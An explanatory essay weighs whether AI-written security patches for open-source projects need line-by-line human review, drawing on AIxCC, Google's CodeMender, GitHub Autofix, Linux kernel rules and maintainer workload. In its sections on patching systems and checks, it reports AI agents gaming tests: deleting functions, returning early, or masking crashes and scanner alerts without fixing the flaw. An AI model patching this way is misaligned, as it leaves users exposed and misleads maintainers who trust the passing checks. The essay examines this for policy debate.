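# Should AI-Generated Security Patches Enter Critical Open-Source Code Without Line-by-Line Human Review?

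## How AI-generated patches are made and checked

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Hospitals, banks and phone makers build on it, and volunteers maintain much of it. Like any software, it contains security flaws, which are mistakes that let an attacker crash a program, read private data or take over a machine. A patch is a set of changes to the source code that repairs a flaw. People used to write nearly all of these patches by hand. AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on text and code that can write both) now find flaws in well-known projects and write patches to fix them.

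Before accepting a fix, a project can rely on automated checks, such as rerunning the program's tests, or require a person to read every changed line. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for systems that find and patch flaws on their own. Two US research agencies, DARPA (defence) and ARPA-H (health), ran it between 2023 and 2025.

### How a patch reaches users

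A contributor downloads the project's current code, edits it, and sends the maintainers a diff, a text that lists the lines removed and added. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide what enters the project. Large projects split this work. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is divided into subsystems such as networking. Most subsystem maintainers keep their own copy of the code, according to the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, so a patch usually enters one of those copies before the main one.

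A project merges a patch when it accepts the patch into its official code, and it then publishes a new version that includes the change. Companies and Linux distributions take their copies from the original project (their "upstream") and pass the new version on to their users. Many users run older versions, so distributions also backport important fixes, which means copying them into the older code. A bad patch spreads the same way, and withdrawing it takes another release at every stage.

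A security patch should remove the root cause, the defect that makes the failure possible, which may be far from the line where the program crashes. It should not break anything that worked before (a regression) or open a new flaw. The same mistake may also appear elsewhere in the code. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from AIxCC. A function in the networking program shadowsocks-libev miscounted the remaining characters before reading the word "true", so it could read past the end of its memory. The code for "false" and "null" contained the same error. The paper's system had an input that triggered only the first error, but its patch corrected all three. A patch for "true" alone would also have stopped that input from causing the failure, and a reviewer would have had to look at the neighbouring lines to notice the other two errors.

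### Four levels of review

People who argue about "human review" often mean quite different amounts of work by it. Four levels cover the main positions:

1. No person involved. Automated checks decide, and the patch merges without anyone looking at it.
2. Approval on test evidence. A person looks at the results of the checks, perhaps with a summary of the change, and approves the patch without reading all of the code.
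3. Line-by-line review. A person reads every changed line before the merge, with enough of the surrounding code to judge it.
4. Line-by-line review with accountability. A person reads the lines and also answers for them afterwards, for instance when the patch causes a regression.

Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the right to submit code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers and appeared with Linux 7.0, though Sasha Levin, the developer who pushed for it, did not commit to enforcing it. How closely the receiving maintainer must also read the patch is a separate question,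 so a proposal to keep or drop human review should specify who must do the review.

### Inside an AI patching system

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, went through the code of all seven AIxCC finalists and found much the same patching sequence in each. (The authors include the leader of the winning team and staff of a company that helped to run the contest.)

The system first has to find a flaw. The standard method is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs until one makes it fail. A small program called a harness feeds the inputs to the code under test, and tools called sanitizers stop the run as soon as the code misuses memory. Zhang and colleagues tried an ordinary fuzzer on the flaws that the organisers had planted for the final, with 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours a run. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java,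 where an input often has to be a well-formed document to reach the faulty code. Language models help because they can read the code, work out the format it requires and write a short script that produces a matching file. Together, the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed.

Next the system reproduces the failure with a proof-of-concept input that reliably triggers the flaw. This filters out false alarms but can also discard real flaws. One planted flaw in systemd, a component of most Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tried the input once discarded it. Three finalists could also write patches without such an input, for flaws that are easy to see but hard to trigger. They held those patches back until later in the task because they had no crash to test them against.

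The system then searches for the root cause. It starts from the crash report, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed, and works outwards through the code. Four of the seven finalists used a separate component for this search. A Java program stuck in a loop typically produces no crash report, so Kim and colleagues had their system take 30 records of what the program was doing while it hung, hoping that the lines repeated across them would point to the loop.

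Once a suspected cause has been identified, a model writes the patch. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) reports that systems in one group of AIxCC tasks had the full source code, the input that caused the crash, the harness, the project's test scripts, and the earlier change that introduced the flaw. Kim and colleagues used several agents (programs in which a model plans and calls tools) in a fixed order of preference, because they had noticed during development that some agents finished quickly by deleting a function or making it return early. Such patches pass when a project has few tests, so a system that accepted the first passing patch would have favored those agents.

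The system builds the patched program, reruns the crashing input and runs the project's tests. If any step fails, the system sends the error back to the model, which tries again until a patch passes or time runs out. Building Wireshark, a network analysis program of 4.9 million lines, took most of the 30 minutes that the winning system allowed for each flaw.

Before submitting, several systems looked for duplicates by running the new patch against other known crashes. If the patch also stopped those crashes, the system treated them all as one flaw.

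### What the checks can and cannot show

Kim and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it builds, stops the known input and passes the functional tests. A plausible patch may still be wrong. Each automated check covers a part of what a reviewer would want to know:

| Check | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The changed code compiles | Whether it behaves correctly |
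| Proof-of-concept input | This input no longer causes the failure | Whether other inputs reach the same defect, or the patch only hides the failure |
| Project's tests | The behaviour that the tests cover still works | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Fuzzing after the patch | No crash turned up in the time allowed | Rarer crashes, and wrong results that cause no crash |
| Static analysis (searching code for known patterns of error without running it) | The tool found none of its patterns | Errors of other kinds |
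| AI reviewer | A model judged the patch sound | Whether that model misses the same things as the model that wrote it |

Six of the seven finalists ran the project's tests, three used a model as a judge, and two fuzzed the patched program, one for 25 seconds and the other for five minutes.

Two wrong patches illustrate the gaps. Kim and colleagues found one among their own system's output, written for a program that crashed while a software library was reading JSON, a common data format. The patch caught the resulting error at the top level and returned an empty value, which stopped the crash but left the defect in the reading code. Zhang and colleagues describe a subtler one, written by an agent they tested on a flaw planted in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files. The flaw let a malicious archive write outside its own folder. A correct fix checks where each link in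 the archive points. The agent's patch instead rewrote relative links as absolute ones, which changes what users get when they unpack an ordinary archive, and no test covered that.

### The AIxCC final

Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal and seven reached the final. The final's scored round took place in the summer of 2025, and DARPA announced the results that August. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on 53 challenges, five of them unscored, built from real C and Java projects such as curl, Wireshark and Apache PDFBox. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model use. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, three unscored practice rounds came first, and during a round the systems had no internet access beyond approved models and the resources needed for building. The organisers wrote most of the planted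 flaws by hand, drawing on old ones for inspiration, so that the flaws could not have been in any model's training data.

AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) favoured repair, giving up to 6 points for a patch and up to 2 for a proof-of-concept input. A correct verdict on someone else's bug report earned up to 1 point, and a team could gain or lose up to 7 by linking the input, patch and report that belonged to one flaw. Points for patches, inputs and verdicts fell over time, to half at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied the points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. This factor is 0.9999 at r = 0.9 and about 0.94 at r = 0.5, so a system that was wrong half the time lost only about 6% of its points. Theori came third with an accuracy of 44%, which a project's maintainers would be unlikely to accept.

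In another respect the contest was stricter than everyday practice. A patch had to apply, build, pass the functional tests and stop every known crashing input for the flaw, including those from rival teams and the organisers. A maintainer with a single bug report usually has only one input to test against. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by Trail of Bits, the team that later came second, says the aim was to reward patches that address the root cause over patches that filter out one input. The competing systems had less to test against than the organisers did, because functional tests came with the challenges only "in many cases" (Trail of Bits, *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway*, 2025).

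The organisers also banned patches that hide a flaw instead of fixing it. They gave the example of a program that releases the same piece of memory twice, which a patch "repairs" by deleting every instruction that releases memory. Kim and colleagues report that automated tests do not reliably catch these patches, and that the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the round. So the systems worked at the first level of review, with no person involved, but the published count of successful patches depends on human judgement.

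### Results and costs

The contest's published success rates differ because the organisers revised the total number of planted flaws. Andrew Carney, the contest's programme manager, used a total of 70 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. The organisers later lowered it to 63, according to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The numbers of flaws found and patched stayed the same, so both percentages rose.

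| | At the announcement | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real, previously unknown flaws found | 18 | 25 |
| Real, previously unknown flaws patched | 11 | 12 |

The teams patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%. DARPA's corrected page mistakenly describes this figure as a share of the flaws "identified"; the teams found 54 flaws and patched 80% of those. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

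The totals from the final understate what such systems could do even at the time, because several broke down. Trail of Bits' system stopped submitting after the third of seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, and a software bug kept another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, from submitting most of its patches. The models used, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind those of late 2026.

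Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, down from two hours at the semifinal. This counts only machine time, not the time organisers spent reading the patches afterwards. DARPA also publicised a figure of about $152, which Carney's slides define as the cost per successful task, whether that task produced an input, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle of linked findings. DARPA compared this figure with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, but a successful task can be much less than a finished fix.

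The seven teams together spent $359,000 on computing and models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched. This figure overstates the cost of a patch, because it includes finding the flaws and seven systems duplicating the same work. Spending by single teams is a better guide. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000 and had 31 patches confirmed, or roughly $3,300 per patch. Theori had the lowest cost per patch, spending about $32,000 on 19 or 20 patches, roughly $1,600 to $1,700 each. Human checking adds to the expense. When Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler patching agents on the planted flaws, the models cost $341 in all, and checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks.

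The counts of real flaws are harder to reconcile. DARPA announced 6 in C and 12 in Java, while Zhang and colleagues list 10 and 15 without explaining the difference. Carney noted in the slides that more information would follow once the reports to maintainers were complete, so the count may have grown. Of the 15 Java flaws in the later list, 14 make a program run out of memory or stack space (the memory that tracks which functions are running).

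One of the real flaws was in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, which could get stuck in a loop when a document's list of pages referred back to itself. The winning system's patch matches the fix that the project merged, except for one blank line. Someone proposed that fix to the maintainers after the system had produced its patch, while the organisers were still evaluating the contest. Kim and colleagues cannot tell whether the fix came from their system.

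## The case for relying on automated checks

AI systems now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and attackers can use a flaw until users install the fix. A computer can also test a patch on millions of inputs while a reviewer is still reading it. Companies and researchers therefore argue for relying more on automated checks. None of the major parties, including DARPA, Google, GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly asks original projects to merge AI patches with no human approval. They propose changing who reads a patch before the maintainer receives it and how much of the checking the maintainer can take on trust.

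### The backlog of known flaws

The best figures on the backlog come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May 2026 the company had reported an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic attributed the low number partly to timing, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and partly to fixes that projects release without announcing them. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

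*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, called the lack of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's public dashboard now describes individual flaws once their disclosure period has ended, but the proportion patched is still low. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws (12%).

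The time it takes to read patches can explain only part of this backlog. Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings, of which outside security firms had checked 6,376, and Anthropic calls this human checking "the rate limiting step". Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, but at least 3,006 of those flaws had no patch that Anthropic knew of. The dashboard does not show how many of them had a finished patch waiting for review. The figures therefore strongly support automating the writing and testing of patches, but give weaker support for skipping line-by-line human review.

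Companies patch their own code faster than open-source projects patch theirs. Anthropic reports that customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says the difference is largely because open-source fixes usually require volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

Delay is dangerous because attackers act quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, states that attackers exploit 28.3% of published flaws within 24 hours of disclosure, though the figure more likely describes only flaws that attackers are known to have used, since they never use most published flaws. Merging a patch sooner removes only some of the danger, because users stay exposed until they install the new version, and attackers can use the public patch to find the weakness in the old code.

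### What running a patch can show

A reviewer who reads a patch has to work out what the program will do, while running the program shows what it does for every input tried. For example, if a patch meant to correct the maximum length of a file name sets it one character too high, a reviewer can easily miss the error. A fuzzer running with a sanitizer can try names of every length and will catch it.

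Testing can also quantify the remaining uncertainty. If *n* inputs chosen at random all run without failure, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of such inputs would fail. A million clean runs put the failure rate below roughly three in a million, which is a more exact estimate than a reviewer's approval provides. But the bound has limited value in security, because fuzzers do not choose inputs purely at random and an attacker needs only one input that works, however rare.

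AI makes thorough testing faster too. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete set of fuzzing tools for a much-reviewed C library in under a day. The company estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks. Its engineers also used AI for differential testing, which runs several programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and treats any difference as a possible error. This can reveal wrong results that ordinary fuzzing misses because they cause no crash. Trail of Bits used these methods to find flaws, but a project could also use differential testing to compare its program before and after a patch.

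Anthropic has applied this reasoning to review itself, in advice included in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, a study by the password manager company 1Password. Anthropic holds that models now produce patches faster than people can verify them, and that verification should become "execution-grounded rather than inspection-based", meaning it should depend more on running the code than on reading it. Anthropic advises keeping experts as the final reviewers "at current model capabilities", which leaves room to drop them later. Of the four levels of review, this is closest to approval on test evidence, though the advice does not specify how much of the code the expert should still read.

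### What DARPA and ARPA-H wanted

The two agencies behind AIxCC wanted people to use the systems outside the contest. When DARPA announced the results in August 2025, the agencies added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure. The finalists also agreed to release their systems as open source. Jennifer Roberts, director of ARPA-H's Resilient Systems Office, said the agency would help the teams bring their work into health care.

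Neither agency proposed that maintainers stop reviewing patches. Human help was banned during the scored round to measure what the systems could do alone, and people still checked the patches afterwards.

### Google's "temporary measure"

Google has gone further than the agencies by describing a human check that it expects to remove. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, introduced CodeMender, an agent that looks for the root cause of a flaw and writes a patch. In six months, the laboratory had added 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. The laboratory argued that people alone would find it increasingly hard to keep up as AI found more flaws.

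At that stage, Google's researchers reviewed every CodeMender patch before submitting it, according to SecurityBrief UK. The agent also had a judging tool that compared the new code with the old to check whether it still behaved as expected. Because the 72 accepted fixes had all passed human review, we can't judge how well CodeMender would have done alone without knowing how many patches the researchers rejected.

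Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* on 29 July that Google had connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, but maintainers used to have to fix them. Now, when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, it sends the crash details and surrounding code to CodeMender. The agent investigates several possible causes in parallel and then writes a patch.

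The system builds each patched program in an isolated environment, confirms that the crash no longer occurs, and runs the functionality tests. If the patch passes, the service attaches it to the vulnerability report. Projects already enrolled receive patches by default and can opt out by changing a setting. Google checks each project's contribution rules and sends no patches to projects that restrict AI code.

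These tests largely match the criteria Kim and colleagues used to call an AIxCC patch "plausible", and plausible patches can be wrong. Google's engineers therefore also review each proposed patch, but only as "a temporary measure during this beta phase". Kilian and Ingram do not report how many patches the engineers reject, which would be the best guide to when Google could safely stop this review.

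Google's engineers review a patch to decide whether to send it, and the project's maintainer decides whether to merge it. If Google ended its review, the maintainer would still make that decision but could be the first person to read the patch. Google would save its engineers' time, but volunteers would have to catch the mistakes those engineers now filter out.

### GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, sells tools that write fixes. Copilot Autofix suggests a repair when a scan finds a flaw in a pull request, which is a proposed change awaiting a merge. Agentic Autofix works for longer on its own, writing a fix, repeating the scan and running the project's tests. The second scan confirms that the alert has gone, but a patch can remove the alert without fixing the flaw by changing the code into a form that the scanner does not recognise.

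In *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, Zorz (2026) asked Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub vice president, who would be responsible if an AI patch closed one flaw and opened another. Oliveira answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of its suggestions and that customers decide what to merge. His answer keeps human approval in place but does not cover what GitHub would owe a customer after a bad patch.

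Oliveira also said that customers fixed their backlog of security alerts at four times the rate of teams working without AI. This figure is GitHub's own and comes from the earlier version of Autofix, which only suggested fixes. It measures how many alerts customers resolved, so it cannot show whether the fixes were correct or whether the newer agent does better.

In a trial with Microsoft, GitHub had people do more of the work before reports reached maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the two companies reduced thousands of raw findings from a Microsoft system codenamed MDASH to 99 private reports for six projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed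 each flaw by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding an ordinary security report had taken 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could begin.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a similar programme on a larger scale. Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to find flaws, and they check each one before reporting it because many are still false alarms. They also write and test patches with the maintainers, who decide what their projects accept. Early on, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes of their own within hours of receiving the reports.

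The companies' own counts allow a rough comparison with Glasswing:

| Programme | Flaws reported | Fixed | Human work before the maintainer received the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) | Security firms checked 1,862; Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without that check |
| Patch the Planet, November 2026 | 2,055 | 472 (23%) | Engineers checked every flaw and wrote patches for 679 |
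| MDASH pilot, 15 November 2026 | 99 | 55 (56%) | Researchers checked every flaw and proposed fixes |

Maintainers fixed a larger share of reported bugs in programmes where outside engineers had done more of the work. The programmes differ in other ways that could explain this, such as the age of the reports and the choice of projects. All six projects in the MDASH pilot had received money from a GitHub security fund, and those in Patch the Planet had agreed to take part.

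In Trail of Bits' running tally for Patch the Planet, 207 finished patches were waiting for a decision from the project, while 1,376 confirmed flaws still needed a patch. In this programme, at least, a shortage of patches held up far more repairs than review did. Trail of Bits has since released tools that let AI agents write patches and look for regressions. These could reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws without removing the maintainer's approval.

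### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel shows how a large project can let AI do much of the sorting of patches and still require a person to approve the result. Its developers backport fixes to several older "stable" versions. Sasha Levin, who helps maintain them, said in a talk that choosing those fixes means looking at about 100 patches a day, of which perhaps five or ten are suitable (Corbet, 2025, *Supporting kernel development with large language models*).

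Levin's tool, AUTOSEL, helps narrow down which patches to backport. It turns each past change into a list of numbers, with similar changes getting similar numbers, and uses these to find earlier decisions that resemble the new case. Several language models then vote on the backport, and if enough are in favour, the tool refers it to the human maintainers. Ts'o (2026) points out in *Quote of the week* that machine learning has helped to select kernel backports since 2018. In this role, the AI chooses among patches that the main kernel has already accepted and need not write any code.

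Even so, some kernel developers objected. When Levin (2025) announced the rewritten tool, the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski replied that "easily 50%" of a recent batch were wrong choices, though he called this a very subjective impression. He also asked to see the models' explanations, and Levin added them to the emails that propose each backport. Another maintainer complained that all of the tool's selections from his work had been pointless. In reply, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, offered to exclude that developer's files and noted that many subsystems had already opted out because they mark their own fixes properly.

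Publishing the reasons started a new dispute, as critics on the mailing lists found some of them false and doubted that anyone was reading the selected patches closely. Levin replied that he reviews and tests patches by hand before they enter the stable versions, and treats the generated explanation as a hint that may be wrong. At the 2025 talk, a listener had asked whether people might come to trust the models too much. Levin agreed that models make mistakes but said that people often do too. The comparison is fair, but a reviewer may still look less carefully once a model has recommended a patch.

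Levin also used a language model to write an entire kernel patch in Linux 6.15, including its description. He reviewed and tested the patch before submitting it under his own name. It replaced one way of storing and looking up data with another, and Levin called it a good example of the small, well-defined tasks that models handle well.

The current rules allow this kind of work but require a person to submit it. It's FOSS reports that developers at the 2025 maintainers' meeting agreed that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. Under current Linux kernel documentation, an AI assistant should try to produce an input that demonstrates any non-trivial bug it finds, then write a fix, build it and confirm that it works. It must state anything it could not test, and it "must never send anything itself". The human submitter must still review the code, so the rules require automated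 checks in addition to human reading, while other proposals would let the checks replace some of that reading.

Developers have argued more about disclosure. The rules asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the model they had used. In July 2026 Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening this to "Assisted-by: LLM", because the longer form gave AI companies free advertising. He said at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before accepting patches. Others wanted to abolish the requirement, but Kroah-Hartman objected that the information was already useful for many patches in his subsystems. By September the shorter form was in the Linux kernel documentation.

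AI-assisted fixes have entered the Linux kernel even with the rules in place. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Cen Zhang, 2026) describes Microsoft's use of MDASH on the kernel, which led to 59 reports and 38 merged fixes. In November 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, said that one part of the kernel, the Berkeley Packet Filter, had received more AI fixes than AI bug reports (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*).

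## The case for a human reading every change

Supporters of human review worry about who has to check AI output, who will understand the code afterwards, and whether a hostile contributor could slip something past the tests. These separate concerns don't all lead to the same rule.

### The cost of checking

Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and games consoles. For several years the project paid people who reported security flaws. In 2025 AI tools made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that did not exist, and Stenberg's small team had to disprove each one.

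LWN, a Linux news site, reported on a talk in which he described his attempts to stop them. He added a form that required reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day, and publicly shaming them helped only a little. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

Stenberg had praised good AI findings well before then. In August 2025 curl received its first accurate report that seemed to come from AI, sent by the team behind Google's flaw-finding agent Big Sleep. The next month the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, most of which he had found with the AI tool ZeroPath. The curl team merged about 50 fixes from that list. Rogers and the bounty hunters both used AI, and Stenberg concluded that the problem was people who sent in whatever a model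 produced.

*High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) reports that slop, the usual word for careless AI output, was no longer a problem for curl. The project had returned in March to HackerOne, a platform for handling security reports, though the post does not mention any new payments. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI. Many of the others described ordinary bugs.

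The better reports made Stenberg's job harder. In April, he described a "plain security report tsunami" that took hours of each day, in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's AI blog (Willison, 2026). In May, Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day, that he was working longer hours than ever, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. A maintainer can close a false report once someone has disproved it, but a true one needs a patch, an announcement and a new release.

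In December 2024, Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, warned about false AI-generated security reports. He said they look legitimate at first and take time to refute, and maintainers often deal with them alone because security reports are confidential. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, quotes him as calling wasted volunteer time "the surest way to burn out maintainers".

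Google's 2025 dispute with FFmpeg was about real flaws. FFmpeg is a largely volunteer project whose code handles video in browsers and operating systems. According to PiunikaWeb's *Google vs FFmpeg* (2025), Google reported flaws that its AI tool Big Sleep had found in August and September, most of them of low or medium severity, and supplied no patches. One flaw, in the code for decoding a LucasArts video format, affected the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 game. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws) recounts that the maintainers mocked this finding and asked why trillion-dollar companies should search volunteers' code without providing fixes.

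The game's age is a weak defence, because an attacker can send a file in an old format to any program that will open it. FFmpeg's complaint about labour is stronger, since Google had paid for the search and left the repair to volunteers. In July 2026, when Google began attaching AI patches to its fuzzing service's reports, Kilian and Ingram acknowledged that finding more flaws "increases the security burden on maintainers".

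### How widespread the burden is

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Linux kernel and many other projects, published a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers in October 2026. *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers had seen contributions grow since generative AI took off, and that respondents estimated 25% of incoming pull requests were slop. In projects with more than 50 contributors, those figures were 69% and 31%.

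In those large projects, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter attributes this to code that looks clean at first but does not fit the project's design or lacks proper tests. The same maintainers named burnout as a concern slightly more often (63%) than the quality of contributions (60%).

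The 25% figure is rough. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, notes that it comes from the estimates of 111 respondents, and that the foundation recruited participants through its own channels and those of partners such as Red Hat, the study's sponsor. The survey also covers all kinds of contributions, so the share of slop among security patches could be quite different.

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Vanderose (2026) looked at pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop. Their number rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. Contributors disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of them. Some maintainers cited a failed build, but others wrote little more than that the code looked AI-generated, so the count partly reflects suspicion.

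Maintainers are also using AI to cope. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey said they used AI to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line before submitting it. If so, many maintainers are repeating a check that the contributor has already made, but they can't easily tell which contributors made it.

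### Whether ready-made patches help

FFmpeg's complaint implies that a report with a patch is better than a report alone, and some foundations agree. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) suggests that projects consider requiring a proposed patch with every report. This May 2026 guide for maintainers comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the Linux Foundation's security group, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). It also asks researchers to supply an input that demonstrates the flaw and tests that would catch its return.

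However, a ready-made patch saves less time than it may seem to. Stenberg says his work on a report includes verifying the claim, judging its severity, writing the patch, working out when the flaw entered the code, writing a public advisory and corresponding with the reporter. If the report comes with a patch, he doesn't have to write one, but he does have to check it. He has also found that AI tools often offer a fix, but that it "usually is not a 100% fix".

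Some maintainers would rather generate the patch themselves. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) advises reporters to send a tested example fix, but warns that the project may not use it, because maintainers know the code better and can direct a model to a better result. According to Machine Herald, Steve Ruiz of tldraw, a drawing tool, began automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders because he had concluded that his team could generate fixes faster than it could review other people's.

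A ready-made patch reduces a maintainer's work mainly when someone competent has already checked it, as Microsoft's researchers did in the trial with GitHub. Otherwise, the maintainer has a second thing to verify.

The workload argument alone therefore does not support line-by-line review by the maintainer. If reading patches takes a lot of time, a project could require less of it, as supporters of automated checks propose, or have submitters do more of it. Most of these maintainers want submitters to do more of the reading because of what happens to the code after the merge.

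### Understanding the code and answering for it

Stenberg explained his reasons in *A human in control* (2026), writing, "We stand for every bit of code we merge – as humans." He wants to know how curl works because that knowledge helps him find bugs, help users and keep the design coherent. He argued that for a project nearly thirty years old, writing a piece of code is a small job compared with maintaining it for decades. A patch that nobody on the team has read may work but still leave the team knowing less about its own program.

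He considers human reviews much better than those of AI tools, which he says cannot yet replace them. But on complicated changes, the tools often find another problem or two after the human reviewers have run out of objections. The curl project uses both kinds of review.

One reply to this argument is that reading does not guarantee understanding, particularly for a tired reviewer at the end of a long queue. Another is that a person can take responsibility for a patch without having read all of it, as managers do for their staff's work. But open-source projects typically give users no guarantees, so taking responsibility for a failed patch mostly means finding and fixing the mistake, often in a hurry. Someone who has read the code is better placed to do that, so the argument is strongest for complex patches and fairly weak for a one-line correction to a length check.

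Some projects refuse AI-generated code altogether, and people sometimes cite them as evidence that AI patches are unsafe. Their reasons are mostly different.

In April 2024, the Linux distribution Gentoo banned contributions made with AI language tools. Its council feared that models might reproduce other people's copyrighted code and that plausible but wrong output would take unfair effort to review. It also objected on ethical grounds to the harm done by the AI industry's energy use and treatment of creative work. The ban covers Gentoo's own work, but Gentoo may still package software whose developers use AI, so its users can receive AI-written patches from upstream.

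In May 2024, the NetBSD operating system project adopted a rule that AI-generated code is presumed "tainted", meaning that its licence is in doubt. Developers need written approval from the project's core team before committing such code.

QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, also banned AI-generated contributions in June 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project doubted that anyone could certify this for a model's output. It still allows people to use AI for research, static analysis and debugging, as long as they don't include the output in their contributions.

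All three rules allowed for exceptions or later revision. RedMonk, a software analyst firm, still listed all three projects as having bans in an overview it compiled after QEMU's decision. It found that most AI policies were more concerned with reviewers' workload and code quality than with legal risks. NetBSD and QEMU, however, adopted their bans mainly because of copyright.

Line-by-line review would not settle the copyright question, because a reviewer can't tell from reading a patch whether the model copied it. Better tests would not settle it either. A project that bans AI code on these grounds would reject correct security patches as well as faulty ones, although its maintainers could still read the report and write their own patch. Only Gentoo's concern about quality bears directly on whether a patch is safe. The bans are also hard to enforce because so few contributors disclose their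 use of AI.

### OpenSSF's position

The large foundations accept AI-generated code and want people to review it. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* says projects should review such code as they would any other contribution. Aniszczyk and colleagues likewise advise against refusing contributions made with AI, partly because maintainers can't reliably tell which ones were.

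When OpenSSF announced a new guide in November 2026, it warned that developers should never trust AI-generated patches "without automated tests and human review", according to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026). Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* warns that such patches can be incomplete or cause new problems. It compares AI systems to junior developers, who do well when a fix is confined to a few adjacent lines but struggle when it depends on knowledge of the wider program.

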